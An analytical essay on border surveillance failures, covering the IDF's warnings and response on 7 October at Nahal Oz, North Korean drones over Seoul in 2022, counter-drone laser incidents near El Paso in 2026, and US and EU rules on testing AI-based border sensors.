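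The observers had reported unusual activity beyond the fence. Rotlevy and colleagues cite a journalist's finding that a senior commander told one soldier to stop raising the same events or face punishment. Their chapter on warnings is titled "It's only a drill". But superiors took some reports seriously. A commander from the Kissufim base reported Hamas men running at the fence one Saturday. Her company commander telephoned at once, troops went out, and by that evening senior officers were discussing what they considered a new tactic.

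According to Israel National News, an expert committee that reviewed the IDF's inquiries accepted that the observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war. Hamas had also tested explosives on the fence to learn how to breach it. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reports that Southern Command did not recognise these tests as preparations and did not tell the directorate responsible for the barrier about them.

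Here the detections were correct, but officers misinterpreted them. Men training near a fence may be rehearsing an attack or just training, and no previous exercise had ended in a mass attack. Each report could reasonably look harmless on its own.

The warning signs would have been more alarming together than separately. Suppose the odds of an imminent mass attack are 1 to 1,000, and that each of three independent signs is five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. One sign raises the probability to only about 0.5%. All three multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to about 11%, easily enough to justify sending more troops. But different bodies held the signs, and a security official told Israel National News' *3 years after 10/7* (2026) that one of the failures was in combining and processing information across those bodies.

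Military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Ynetnews counts at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the Gaza Division and its Northern Brigade discussed signs of an impending threat the night before the attack, but nobody passed them to the border battalions, for fear of exposing intelligence sources.

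Detection itself failed at least once. From about 6 p.m. on 6 October, Hamas briefed an assault platoon in Shijaiyah, a neighbourhood one or two kilometres from the border. An IDF observation battalion should have covered the area, but nobody noticed the briefing. If it took place indoors, though, no camera on the fence could have shown it.

At about 4 a.m., a sensor alert at the fence closed a nearby route for a few minutes, according to *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025). Ynetnews instead reports two breaches. Both say that investigators considered the event unrelated, or probably unrelated, to the attack. According to Ynetnews, it made the army cautious enough to delay the morning patrol, which left fewer soldiers along the fence.

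### Thirty-nine minutes at Nahal Oz

Hamas's rockets began to fall at 6:29 a.m. The best evidence for what followed comes from the Nahal Oz base, 850 metres from the fence, because investigators had radio recordings and video from security cameras, armoured vehicles and the attackers. The table combines the accounts of Shoval and Ynetnews.

| Time | What the observers reported or the attackers did | Response |
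|---|---|---|
| 6:29 | Rockets fall; observers see attackers approaching the fence | Soldiers run to shelters |
| 6:31 | An observer reports the first group before it breaches the fence | The sector commander announces an infiltration by radio |
| 6:33 | An observer reports an explosion at the main fence | A company commander confirms a large incident |
| 6:37–6:38 | Observers report a breach in the last fence before the base | They request mortar fire but cannot reach the outpost |
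| 6:42 | The observers' commander, Shir Eilat, reports the positions of both sides | The brigade sends reserves |
| About 6:45 | Some 65 attackers have reached the base | Most fighters are in position; two tanks start to move |
| 7:05–7:08 | Attackers break into the base | Defenders have fallen back to the shelters |

The attackers reached the base about 14 minutes after the first radio report. Hamas had planned to get there within 15 minutes because it calculated that a tank would need that long to arrive. Even a perfect alarm at the fence could therefore have given the defenders barely enough time. Earlier warning would have had to come from farther inside Gaza or from intelligence.

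The base had 162 soldiers that Saturday, about half its weekday strength, and only 81 of them were fighters. One sentry guarded the gate, the watchtowers were empty and the machine guns were in storage. The soldiers had never practised defending the base. The attackers killed 53 soldiers there, including 16 observers, and took ten captive.

Eilat also used See-Shoot. An observer told Rotlevy and colleagues that she hit several attackers before the system stopped working altogether, so at least one gun station could still fire after the attack began.

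### What the drones destroyed

Hamas used small drones to attack the equipment on the fence. C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say* (2023) describes video of one drone dropping an explosive at a communications tower and another apparently blowing up a machine-gun turret. Ynetnews' *Step-by-step* describes footage of a drone attacking a See-Shoot station. Hamas claimed to have used 35 drones in the initial strike, while the IDF counted 57 in the whole attack. None of these sources reports how many cameras and guns survived.

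Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes that the loss of communications and surveillance equipment left Israeli forces unable to form an accurate picture. That seems right for much of the border. At Nahal Oz, however, the observers kept reporting, and senior commanders could not save the base even though, according to Shoval, they knew from the beginning how serious the situation there was.

### Testing the claim that technology failed

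#### Classification

There is little evidence of classification error that morning. The attackers were armed and blowing up the fence, which made them easy to identify. Observers at Nahal Oz recognised them within two minutes, and nothing in the inquiry's timeline suggests that the observers mistook them for farmers or animals.

The closest case to such an error occurred at the Kerem Shalom base. An observer there heard a colleague report a pickup truck and four people 100 metres from the fence. She briefly thought her colleague had got the distance wrong, but then saw them herself.

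The software made mistakes on ordinary days. An observer from Nahal Oz told Rotlevy and colleagues that it sometimes raised an alert only when a person was 50 metres from the fence, instead of 150 or 200. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 50 metres in 36 seconds and 150 metres in 107. She said that superiors tended to blame the observer before discovering the software fault. Late alerts do not explain what happened on 7 October, but the misplaced blame is a good reason to record software errors separately from human ones.

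#### Overload

JNS reports that the IDF found about 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches, with seven boats and six paragliders, under cover of 3,889 rockets. These figures don't show how many alarms each observer faced. The Kerem Shalom observer recalled so many red lines across her screen that her replacement, who was new, panicked. The rockets had started just as the shift was changing.

An officer told Rotlevy and colleagues that drills had involved 12 to 15 attackers at one place, or several raids one after another, but never simultaneous raids. An IDF officer who showed the researchers round Nahal Oz said that commanders sent out small groups as if each report concerned a separate squad. The individual sightings were correct, but commanders were slow to recognise them as parts of one invasion.

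#### Lost equipment

A hypothetical calculation gives a rough idea of how much the loss of the guns mattered. Suppose an observer with a working station needs 20 seconds to aim at, identify and shoot one attacker, and never misses. Shooting the 65 attackers who first reached Nahal Oz would take one observer about 22 minutes. The attackers covered the distance from the last fence in about six minutes, so stopping them would take four observers with four guns. Undamaged stations could therefore have helped a great deal at a single base. Shooting all 5,500 attackers would take 31 hours of observers' time, divided among the guns in range.

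#### Assumptions and staffing

The evidence is strongest for mistaken assumptions and thin staffing. Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* reports that planners believed Hamas did not want a large war and that the barrier could easily stop a cross-border attack. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the border force was the minimum for everyday threats. Security sources cited by Middle East Eye put it at 767 soldiers, so the attackers outnumbered them by about seven to one. If both sides had spread out evenly, about 48 attackers would have faced fewer than seven soldiers at each breach.

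These causes also explain why correct alerts achieved so little. If its cameras and guns had worked, the IDF would probably have lost fewer people but, with the same troops, still lost ground. Several times as many troops, ready at dawn and expecting an attack, could have acted on the reports that observers did send. This is a counterfactual judgement, but the 14 minutes at Nahal Oz are hard to explain any other way.

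The Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the official findings. People decide how much to rely on a sensor, and they can rely on it too much even if it works.

The IDF investigated itself, and some of its generals resisted the inquiry. One warned of "mud fights and finger-pointing", according to Ynetnews' *Inside IDF's secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures*. The video makes the timeline at Nahal Oz fairly reliable, but explanations of what commanders believed depend much more on what they told colleagues.

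### How trust in a barrier thins the force behind it

The Gaza barrier cost $1.1 billion, and The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that people hailed it as an "iron wall". The Jerusalem Post says the fence was meant mainly to mark the border, delay intruders and provide warning, and that General Staff investigations found it did so. But the army had come to assume that nobody could get through, or that soldiers would hit any group that tried.

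A barrier that only delays attackers is useless unless troops arrive during the delay. But when a barrier stops most of the small incursions that occur every month, the troops in reserve have little to do and look unnecessary. A commander who needs troops on other fronts can then move them without any visible harm. Years of quiet are good evidence that the barrier stops small groups, but they provide no evidence of how it would perform in a mass attack, because nobody has attempted one.

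See-Shoot also made it possible to replace soldiers with remote-controlled guns. Defense Update praised the stations for taking over some of the risky work of rapid-reaction forces, and Defense Industry Daily noted that Israel was replacing patrols with technology while keeping infantry in reserve. The reserve provided much of the safety of that arrangement, because if a gun has replaced the soldiers behind a fence, a drone that destroys the gun leaves no one there to defend it.

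By 2023 the army had cut that reserve. In about 2020, the General Staff allowed bases to halve their combat forces at weekends, assuming that an attack would come on a weekday. Whole bases had once taken up defensive positions at dawn, but by 2023 only command posts and standby platoons did. Ynetnews' *'40 minutes too late'* reports that no military post stood between the border and Nir Oz, a village where 385 civilians were present that morning. Between 400 and 500 attackers overran it without meeting any soldiers.

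### When the person at the fence is harmless

A remote gun also makes it easier to shoot the wrong person. Suppose that one in 200 people who approach a fence intends an attack, and that observers judge 95% of attackers and 1% of everyone else to be a threat. Out of 20,000 people, they would pick out 95 attackers and 199 harmless people, so two thirds of those picked out would be harmless. Under the illustrative figures in the first section, a weapon should fire only when the probability that its target is an attacker is at least 91%. Observers would reach that only if they misjudged no more than about one harmless person in 2,100.

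On 7 October, nearly everyone coming through the fence in the first minutes was an attacker, so even a crude judgement would usually have been right. This changed once Hamas had taken hostages. Helicopter pilots recognised a military vehicle attackers had stolen from Nahal Oz but did not fire, because they suspected captured soldiers were inside. A classifier that labelled the vehicle "hostile" would have been right about who was driving but would not have helped the pilots decide whether to fire.

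Defense Update calls the Sentry Tech stations "instrumental" in keeping Hamas fighters from the fence, but it gives no count of shots or mistaken shootings. Snipers are also posted along the fence, as they were on the day before the attack, so a death there is evidence about the remote stations only if someone has established that the shot came from one.

### The border in 2026

Israel National News reported in October 2026 that the army was developing a more advanced version of See-Shoot. The army had moved some operations rooms farther from the border and planned to move or fortify the rest, but some were still unfortified. Observers would receive weapons training, and a new agency would combine their reports with those of combat soldiers.

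Several officers told Rotlevy and colleagues that moving the rooms back was a mistake. At Kissufim, a deputy battalion commander had gone to the observers' screens before deciding where to send his troops, which he could not have done if the room had been in another town. Having the room nearby gives commanders a better picture, but only while somebody can defend it.

Work on the barrier itself began in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. It includes stronger gates, flood protection, openings that let troops cross quickly, and defences against very low-flying drones. The defence ministry is also preparing to add new intelligence-gathering systems. In the villages, civilians now watch security cameras around the clock from regional centres. *Israel has overhauled the defense of Gaza border communities* (Hasten, 2026) reports that an official admitted attackers had breached cameras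 on 7 October, and that new passwords and security checks followed.

The largest change is that Israeli troops now hold a line inside Gaza, the Yellow Line, which separates Israeli-held territory from the rest. The Wall Street Journal's *A glimpse inside Gaza shows how Israel's military footprint is expanding* reports 32 outposts along it. The added distance gives the villages more warning. The attackers took about six minutes to cover the last 850 metres to Nahal Oz, and at that pace they would need about 21 minutes to cover three kilometres.

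Soldiers on the new line also face new decisions about whom to shoot. Ynet's *חמאס מנסה להתעצם, וישראל מתמרנת בין טראמפ לבוחרי הליכוד* describes a reporter's visit in August 2026 to an outpost above Shijaiyah equipped with optical and radar sensors. Soldiers there had received a report of possible fighters in a ruined house and sent a small drone, which showed a person moving inside. The officer in charge said that this might be one of the group, but that the person was unarmed at that moment, so his team did not have to act. The sensors had correctly detected a human, and the decision depended on whether a weapon was visible. Under that rule, soldiers can spare a fighter who has put down his rifle or kill a civilian whose tool looks like a rifle on the screen.

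## Drones, birds and balloons: Seoul in 2022 and El Paso in 2026

Engineers designed most border sensors to find people and vehicles on the ground. Border forces now also have to find small drones, such as those that attacked the gun stations on the Gaza fence, and distinguish them from birds, aircraft and balloons. South Korea failed to shoot down five North Korean drones in December 2022, and on the next two days it sent fighter jets after birds and balloons. Near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026, US border officers fired a military laser at an object that unnamed officials later called a party balloon. About two weeks later, the US military shot down a drone that belonged to the officers' agency.

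### How drones differ from birds and balloons

An object's radar cross-section describes the strength of its echo as the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. Experiments have found that small drones and birds have similar cross-sections, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). A foil party balloon can produce a clear echo because its metal coating reflects radio waves well. A metal sphere half a metre across has a cross-section of about 0.2 square metres.

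Speed helps a little in telling drones from birds and balloons. Many birds and many small drones fly at 10 to 20 metres a second. A balloon drifts with the wind, so software can subtract the wind's velocity from the object's and check whether anything is left. If an object moves east at 8 metres a second in a west wind of the same speed, it is probably drifting. But the wind at the object's height may differ from the wind at the nearest weather station, and a drone can fly slowly downwind.

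The most distinctive feature of a multirotor drone is its spinning propellers. An approaching object raises the frequency of a radar echo by

f = 2v / λ

where v is the object's speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. For a radar with a 3 cm wavelength, a drone approaching at 10 metres a second shifts the echo by about 670 hertz. A propeller blade 12 cm long that turns 100 times a second has a tip speed of about 75 metres a second. Some blades are approaching the radar while others are moving away, so they spread weak echoes up to 5,000 hertz on either side of the body's. This pattern is called a micro-Doppler signature. A bird's wingtip, moving at perhaps 5 metres a second relative to its body, spreads the echo by only about 330 hertz and does so in a slow beat. A balloon has no moving parts and produces neither pattern.

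However, a drone's propellers return a much weaker echo than its body, and echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. Suppose the propellers return a hundredth as much power as the body, and the radar can just detect the body at 6 km. It can then detect the propellers only within about 1.9 km (6 divided by the fourth root of 100). Between those two distances, the operator has a track but no propeller signature, so this is where a bird and a drone are hardest to tell apart.

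A camera has a similar problem. The thermal camera described earlier, with a 10-degree view 640 pixels wide, covers about 55 cm per pixel at 2 km, so a party balloon fills less than one pixel. Zooming in to a 1-degree view would make the balloon about nine pixels wide, perhaps enough to tell a round shape from one with four arms. But that view is only 35 metres wide at 2 km, so an object crossing it at 10 metres a second leaves it within four seconds unless the camera follows. The radar therefore has to point the camera accurately.

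Radio receivers can pick up signals between a drone and its pilot, which birds and balloons do not produce. Detecting a control signal is strong evidence of a drone, but the signal may be faint or lost among a city's other transmissions, so failing to detect one is weaker evidence that no drone is there. Microphones can also pick up propeller noise at short range.

Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms because radars detect so many harmless objects. The South Korean military says its radars pick up thousands of tracks a day from civilian aircraft, birds and drones. If 3,000 harmless tracks appeared each day and the classifier labelled 1% of them as hostile drones, it would raise 30 false alerts a day, or about 55,000 in five years. The five drones of December 2022 were the first known North Korean drone incursion in five years, according to Jang, in *When North Korean Drones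 Roamed Over Seoul... Anti-Aircraft Guns Left 'Helpless'*.

### Ninety-five minutes to an alert

On the morning of 26 December 2022, one of five North Korean drones flew over northern Seoul, while the other four flew around Ganghwa Island and west of the capital. Asia Economy's *North Korean drone stirs our airspace for 7 hours* reports that the military judged those four to be a diversion. South Korean forces fired more than 100 rounds but hit none of the drones. They sent up 20 aircraft, according to Daum's *South Korea's military apologizes for failure against North's UAVs*, and one of them, a KA-1 light attack plane, crashed.

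The military's inquiry reconstructed who knew what and when. The times in the table come from Oh's *North Korea Drone Response Situation Communication, Power Operation, and Training 'Overall Inadequate'*, Jung's (2023) *South Korean drones sent to North was 'exercise of self-defense': military*, and Yang and Jang's *Military Admits 'Comprehensive Failures' in Responding to North Korean Drones*.

| Time | What happened |
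|---|---|
| 10:19 | An air-defence unit of the army's 1st Corps, on the border north of Seoul, notices a track |
| 10:25 | The unit judges it to be a drone, and the corps learns of it |
| About 10:50 | Capital Defense Command, which protects Seoul, detects a drone near the presidential no-fly zone |
| 11:00 | The 1st Corps passes on the news by landline |
| 11:27 | Capital Defense Command contacts the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
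| 11:36 | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs learns of the intrusion |
| About 12:00 | The military issues its anti-drone alert |
| 12:12 | The chairman reports to the president |

The first identification took six minutes, and the alert followed about 95 minutes later. A perfect classifier could have saved at most those six minutes. At 100 km/h, the speed Jang gives, a drone covers 10 km in six minutes and more than 40 km in the 25 minutes between the first identification and the detection over Seoul. If the 1st Corps had told the capital's defenders at once, they would have known what to look for before the drone arrived.

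According to Jung, Capital Defense Command knew nothing of the earlier detection and spent another 37 minutes assessing the situation before it called the Joint Chiefs. The military had a network for passing such warnings quickly, but the 1st Corps did not use it, and Capital Defense Command was not connected to the air-defence network until the following month. Each unit therefore had to judge its radar track in isolation, although a drone crossing the border at 10:19 made it far more likely that a suspicious track near Seoul half an hour later was a drone.

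The accounts differ on how sure the first unit was. Oh writes that it identified a drone at 10:25, whereas Yang and Jang measure the delay from the assessment of an "anomalous track" to the alert. If the operators had only called the track unusual, uncertainty about what it was might explain some of the delay. Yang and Jang also report that technical limits left the first judgement mostly to the equipment's operators. The public record therefore indicates that people rather than software made the initial identification in this case.

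The alert, called Durumi, was poorly suited to small drones. The inquiry found that forces needed to deploy surveillance and weapons against them at the same time, which the procedure made difficult. Troops had also trained against a 500MD helicopter, which is much larger than the drones, so they had little practice at finding a faint radar echo.

The late warning left the military less time to respond, but the public evidence does not show that an earlier one would have led to a shoot-down. Lieutenant General Kang Shin-chul, the operations director of the Joint Chiefs, acknowledged that the military lacked the means to detect and strike surveillance drones with a wingspan under three metres, PBS reports. According to Jang, the anti-aircraft guns on the ground never detected the drones effectively and were not used. Shooting over a city can also kill people below, and the Joint Chiefs said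 using air-defence weapons near an airport first required a request to suspend flights.

Jang reports that the drone was over Seoul for about an hour. If it arrived at 10:50, it would have left at about the time of the alert. Opposition politicians suspected that commanders had reacted only after it was back across the border, and the Joint Chiefs' report to parliament did not give the time of its return. The inquiry led to warnings for about ten officers, including the commanders of the 1st Corps and Capital Defense Command, according to Asia Economy's *Drone Inspection Results... Controversy Over 'Self-Audit and Self-Discipline' Again*.

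### Dots over the presidential office

For ten days, the military also denied that a drone had entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office, which has a radius of 3.7 km. According to Daum's *The Military's Response to North Korean Drones Was "Altogether Incompetent"*, the drone had repeatedly appeared on radar and vanished, leaving scattered dots instead of a line, and operators watching live did not recognise it as a drone. Inspectors later joined the dots in the recording and concluded that it had passed through the northern edge of the zone.

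An intermittent echo is hard to follow because tracking software can take much longer to start a track. Suppose the software needs three detections in a row. If the radar detects an object on 90% of its sweeps, starting a track takes about four sweeps on average. If it detects the object on only 40%, the average is about 24. With a sweep every five seconds, that takes about two minutes. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover about 3.4 km in that time and could cross the edge of the zone without being tracked. Requiring only two detections in a row would start tracks much sooner, but the software would also track more birds. South Korea has not published the settings its radars used.

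The inspectors had an easier task than the operators because they knew that a drone had been over Seoul that morning, roughly when it had arrived and which way it was flying, so they could look for dots that fitted. The operators had to pick out the same dots from everything else on the screen. The later analysis therefore shows that the radar recorded some evidence of the drone, but not that an alert operator should have recognised it in time.

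The public denials were harder to excuse. On 27 December the Joint Chiefs said that no track had entered the zone, and two days later their spokesman dismissed an opposition lawmaker's claim that one had as a groundless rumour. At that point they knew only that no operator had identified such a track. Inspectors had started joining the radar dots into a track on the day of the first denial.

### Fighters sent after birds and balloons

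After missing the drones, the military reacted to objects it would probably have ignored a week earlier. On 27 and 28 December, it scrambled fighter jets in response to unidentified radar tracks. These turned out to be balloons and flocks of birds, according to Asia Economy's *JCS Faces 'Misjudgment After Misjudgment' Over N. Korean Drone*.

Birds and balloons had presumably appeared on the same radars for years, but commanders now judged the risk differently. A real incursion made another one more likely, and public anger made another miss more damaging to the people in charge. Under the decision rule in the first section, both are reasons to respond to weaker evidence. However, the political damage from a second miss would fall mostly on the commanders, while an unnecessary scramble endangered aircrews and anyone under their flight path. One of the aircraft sent up against the real drones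 had already crashed.

### The laser near El Paso

In early 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to use a high-energy laser from Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, against drones. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*, which draws on CBS News and The New York Times, reports that the military trained CBP officers to use the laser. They told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they would use it at some point in a ten-day window.

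The FAA wanted to assess the danger to aircraft first and, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, was due to discuss this with the Pentagon on 20 February. According to the Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, documents obtained by The New York Times indicate that a senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned defence and CBP officials that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped.

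| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 February | CBP fires the laser at a supposed cartel drone; the Pentagon tells the FAA that tests will continue |
| 10 February | The FAA announces a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso |
| 11 February | The FAA lifts the closure after 7 hours 24 minutes |
| 25 or 26 February | The military shoots down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock |
| 7 March | Officials test the laser at White Sands Missile Range |
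| 10 April | The FAA and the Pentagon announce a safety agreement |

The closure covered a radius of 10 nautical miles up to about 18,000 feet. Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026) records that 19% of the airport's traffic that day was cancelled. According to The Independent, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford ordered the closure without consulting the White House or defence officials. The closure was due to end just after the meeting planned for 20 February, which suggests that he meant to keep the airspace shut until the agencies had met, though no official has confirmed this.

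Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first explained the closure as a response by the FAA and the military to an incursion by a cartel drone, and said that "the threat has been neutralized". Later that day, officials said that testing of the laser had prompted the closure (Crellin, 2026, *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*). An Associated Press report in The Texas Tribune (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that the Pentagon had allowed CBP to use the laser and that this had led to the closure. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said that drones had been crossing from Mexico for as long as they had existed, so an incursion alone would not explain why the FAA had suddenly shut the airspace.

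#### Did the laser hit a balloon?

The balloon story comes from unnamed officials, who do not all agree. One told NPR that CBP had shot down the object, which now appeared to be a mylar party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). Two sources told ABC News that the laser had brought down an object, but only one called it a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026). Several sources also gave The New York Times the balloon account. But two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that CBP had fired and hit nothing (*U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

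These accounts may describe different shots. The FAA lawyer had objected to laser tests over several days, so CBP or the military could have fired more than once. "Nothing was hit" could also mean that no drone was hit. The balloon account is more likely to be right, because more sources support it and it embarrasses the government that employs them. But different news outlets may have relied on the same few people, and no one has published a video or a photograph of the wreckage.

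How CBP came to identify the object as a drone is also not public. Software may have mislabelled a radar track or camera image (a classifier error), an officer may have misidentified the object on a screen (a human recognition error), or an officer may have accepted the software's wrong label (possibly automation bias). These errors have different remedies, so the reports of a party balloon alone are not enough to decide whether CBP needs better software or better training.

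#### Two separate failures

Correctly identifying the balloon would have spared CBP a good deal of ridicule but would probably not have kept the airport open. The FAA had threatened to close the airspace before CBP fired at the balloon. It objected to the uncoordinated use of a laser near a civilian airport, which would have been just as dangerous against a real cartel drone, because a beam that misses its target continues into the sky behind it.

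If CBP and the FAA had coordinated perfectly, the officers could still have fired at a balloon, but aircraft would have been safely out of the way and the false alarm would have done little harm. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026) reports that each laser shot costs around $3, so a crew may see little reason to wait for better evidence. The larger loss, in this case a fifth of a day's flights at a city's airport, falls on people outside the control room.

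### When the drone is one of your own

In the next laser incident, near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, the military shot down a CBP drone. The Associated Press dates this to Thursday, 26 February, while Shepardson, writing for Reuters, gives 25 February. The FAA widened an existing flight ban in the area, but this time it did not affect commercial flights.

In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. They did not explain why it seemed threatening, or whether software or a soldier had made that judgement. Three leading Democrats on House committees blamed the administration for sidestepping a bill to train drone operators and improve communication between the agencies. People familiar with the episode told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had not properly coordinated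 with the FAA (*Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn't Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says*, 2026).

The object near Fort Hancock was a drone, so a drone detector would have been right to raise an alert. The mistake was about who was flying it. Camera and radar data are often not enough to identify the operator, because police, farmers and smugglers can all buy the same model. If hostile and friendly operators fly identical drones in the same way, the images do not change the odds that a drone is hostile. A sharper camera or a better classifier would not help in that case, but information from another source, such as a flight plan, could.

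Suppose that 20 drones fly along a stretch of border in one day, 18 of them friendly and two flown by smugglers. A perfect drone detector alerts on all 20, so only 10% of its alerts are for hostile drones. If shared flight plans identify 17 of the friendly drones and the system stops alerting on those, two of the three remaining alerts (67%) are for hostile drones.

Sharing flight data greatly reduces the number of mistakes, but it puts any friendly drone missing from the list in more danger. An operator who knew the numbers would assume that an unlisted drone was probably hostile, whereas without the list the same operator would assume that any given drone was probably harmless.

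#### A flight plan that stopped with one officer

South Korea's best-documented case of this kind happened on 30 July 2026, when US Marines flew a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone over Paju, near the inter-Korean border, during an exercise with South Korean marines. A radar and a thermal observation device picked it up. The army's 1st Corps, which had noticed the first drone in 2022, logged an unidentified aircraft and issued a Durumi alert.

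Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. drone nearly downed in chain-of-command breakdown* reports the Joint Chiefs' finding that a US officer texted the flight plan to a South Korean officer at the 1st Corps the day before the flight. The South Korean officer did not pass it on to superiors or to the units on watch. It was therefore true both that US forces had shared the plan and that the South Korean military had never approved the flight.

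According to The Korea Times' *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (2026), the text message mentioned only a previously approved altitude for live firing, while the drone's actual altitude was in a document attached as a photograph. The officer apparently took the message for a routine notice about a flight low enough for the corps to handle itself. The drone was due to fly higher, which required written approval that the US side had not obtained from the Air Force Operations Command. Both sides had used text messages for so long that they no longer followed the formal procedure.

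Early press reports also contained errors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. military drone mistaken for unidentified aircraft, border evacuation alert triggered* at first described the aircraft as a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through an onboard camera. It also opens by saying that civilians were evacuated, but later says that village heads received a message telling people to take shelter and that no evacuation took place. Stars and Stripes (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's report that troops had prepared to shoot the drone down.

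Troops held their fire because, on a closer look, they judged that the aircraft's shape and flight path did not match those of a North Korean drone. They followed it until it landed and confirmed that it was American. The picture was useful in this case because the two sides flew different models. But it came only after the alert, and troops had time to use it because the drone was not attacking anything. A force that expects an armed drone to strike within a minute could not wait for it to land.

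The defence ministry removed the corps commander, Lieutenant General Han Ki-seong, from duty. It cited several recent matters, including an order to keep weapons at guard posts unloaded, so the drone incident was not the only reason. A military source told The Korea Times that disciplining individuals would not be enough to prevent similar incidents.

Four days after the Marine drone, troops in the same corps's area had to check a civilian drone. The corps had approved the flight in advance, but only below 500 feet, and in the afternoon the drone flew higher. Asia Economy's *JCS Responds to Seong Iljong's 'Friendly Drone Misidentification' Claim* reports that troops then had to work out whether it was the approved drone or an intruder. An opposition lawmaker said the troops had nearly issued another Durumi alert, while the Joint Chiefs called the check normal procedure. The units had the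 flight data this time, but it was not enough to identify the drone because the drone had departed from its plan.

A drone could also identify itself in flight. *μDopplerTag* (2026) describes tags that give the radar echoes of cooperating drones a recognisable micro-Doppler pattern, which a neural network identifies. A radar operator could then recognise a friendly drone even without having received its flight plan. But a missing tag would not prove that a drone was hostile, because a friendly agency might not have fitted one.

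### The laser returns

The FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at White Sands, New Mexico, in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026). In April, the FAA (2026) announced that proper safety controls were in place and that the system did not pose an undue risk to passenger aircraft. The resulting agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026).

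That finding addresses the FAA's complaint from February, but it covers only what the beam might do to an airliner. A laser that is safe for airliners can still hit a balloon or a CBP drone. Preventing that depends on how crews identify their targets and on whether other agencies tell the crews about their own flights.

The military used the laser again on 25 and 26 August, bringing down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. By early September, it had brought down 11 in ten days. CBS News calls the August shots the weapon's first use against suspicious drones, but the military had already used it in February on a CBP drone that it had found suspicious.

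CBS News also watched a demonstration in which soldiers used a game controller to follow a small quadcopter on a camera feed and fired once they had it in view. People evidently did the aiming, but they knew the target was a drone because their colleagues had just launched it, so the demonstration tested the weapon and not identification.

Military officials said that drone activity in the valley had fallen by about 75% since the laser's first use, but acknowledged that the cartels might have changed their routes. Two weeks is also a short period, and owners of harmless drones have good reason to stay away from a laser too. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the military was shooting at the right drones.

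Estimates of drone traffic vary widely. The head of US Northern Command told Congress in 2024 that there were about 1,000 drone incursions a month on the southern border, or 12,000 a year. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) gives more than 27,000 reported incursions for 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, and a count of reports can include birds, balloons and repeat sightings of the same drone.

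The laser at least leaves wreckage to examine. The quadcopter in the demonstration lost its battery and damaged a propeller but was still recognisable, so soldiers who recover a target can establish whether it was a drone and perhaps whose it was. This is harder if the target falls on the Mexican side, and US officials did not initially say which country's airspace the three August drones were in. Corpi reports that their operators have not been identified.

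## Who is required to measure the error rates

None of the main American and European rules on border surveillance sets a maximum rate of misses or false alarms. Most require some testing, but they leave the standard to the agency that uses the system or the company that makes it. None requires either to publish the error rates.

| Rule | Who tests | Must the test cover errors in the field? | Who sees the results |
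|---|---|---|---|
| US spending law of 2025 (towers) | CBP | Not specified | CBP |
| DHS test policy (major purchases) | An independent test agent | Yes, against goals set for the programme | DHS officials |
| Federal rule on high-impact AI | The agency | Partly, if the agency classes the use as high-impact | Mainly the agency |
| Directive 3000.09 (US military weapons) | The armed services | Yes, in realistic conditions | Defence officials |
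| EU AI Act (listed border uses) | The manufacturer | Partly, through monitoring after sale | The buyer and regulators |

### What a tower must pass

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US spending law of July 2025, gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, says CBP may spend this money on towers along the southwestern and northern borders only if it has "tested and accepted" them as able "to deliver autonomous capabilities". The section defines an autonomous system as one designed to use AI or similar methods to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest" in real time, so that it can adjust its operation without continuous human control.

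The condition addresses errors only through the word "accurately" and sets no numerical standard. The word describes what the system is designed to do, which is easier to show than its performance in the desert. CBP decides how to test the system and what counts as passing. It does not have to publish the result or repeat the test after a software update.

Congress used the same wording in the *Secure America Act* (2026), which gave CBP another $3.45 billion in June 2026. The American Immigration Council (2026) notes that this law has no specific reporting and oversight provisions. According to Biometric Update, a separate DHS funding law from the same year bars CBP from spending its infrastructure money on surveillance systems that are not autonomous.

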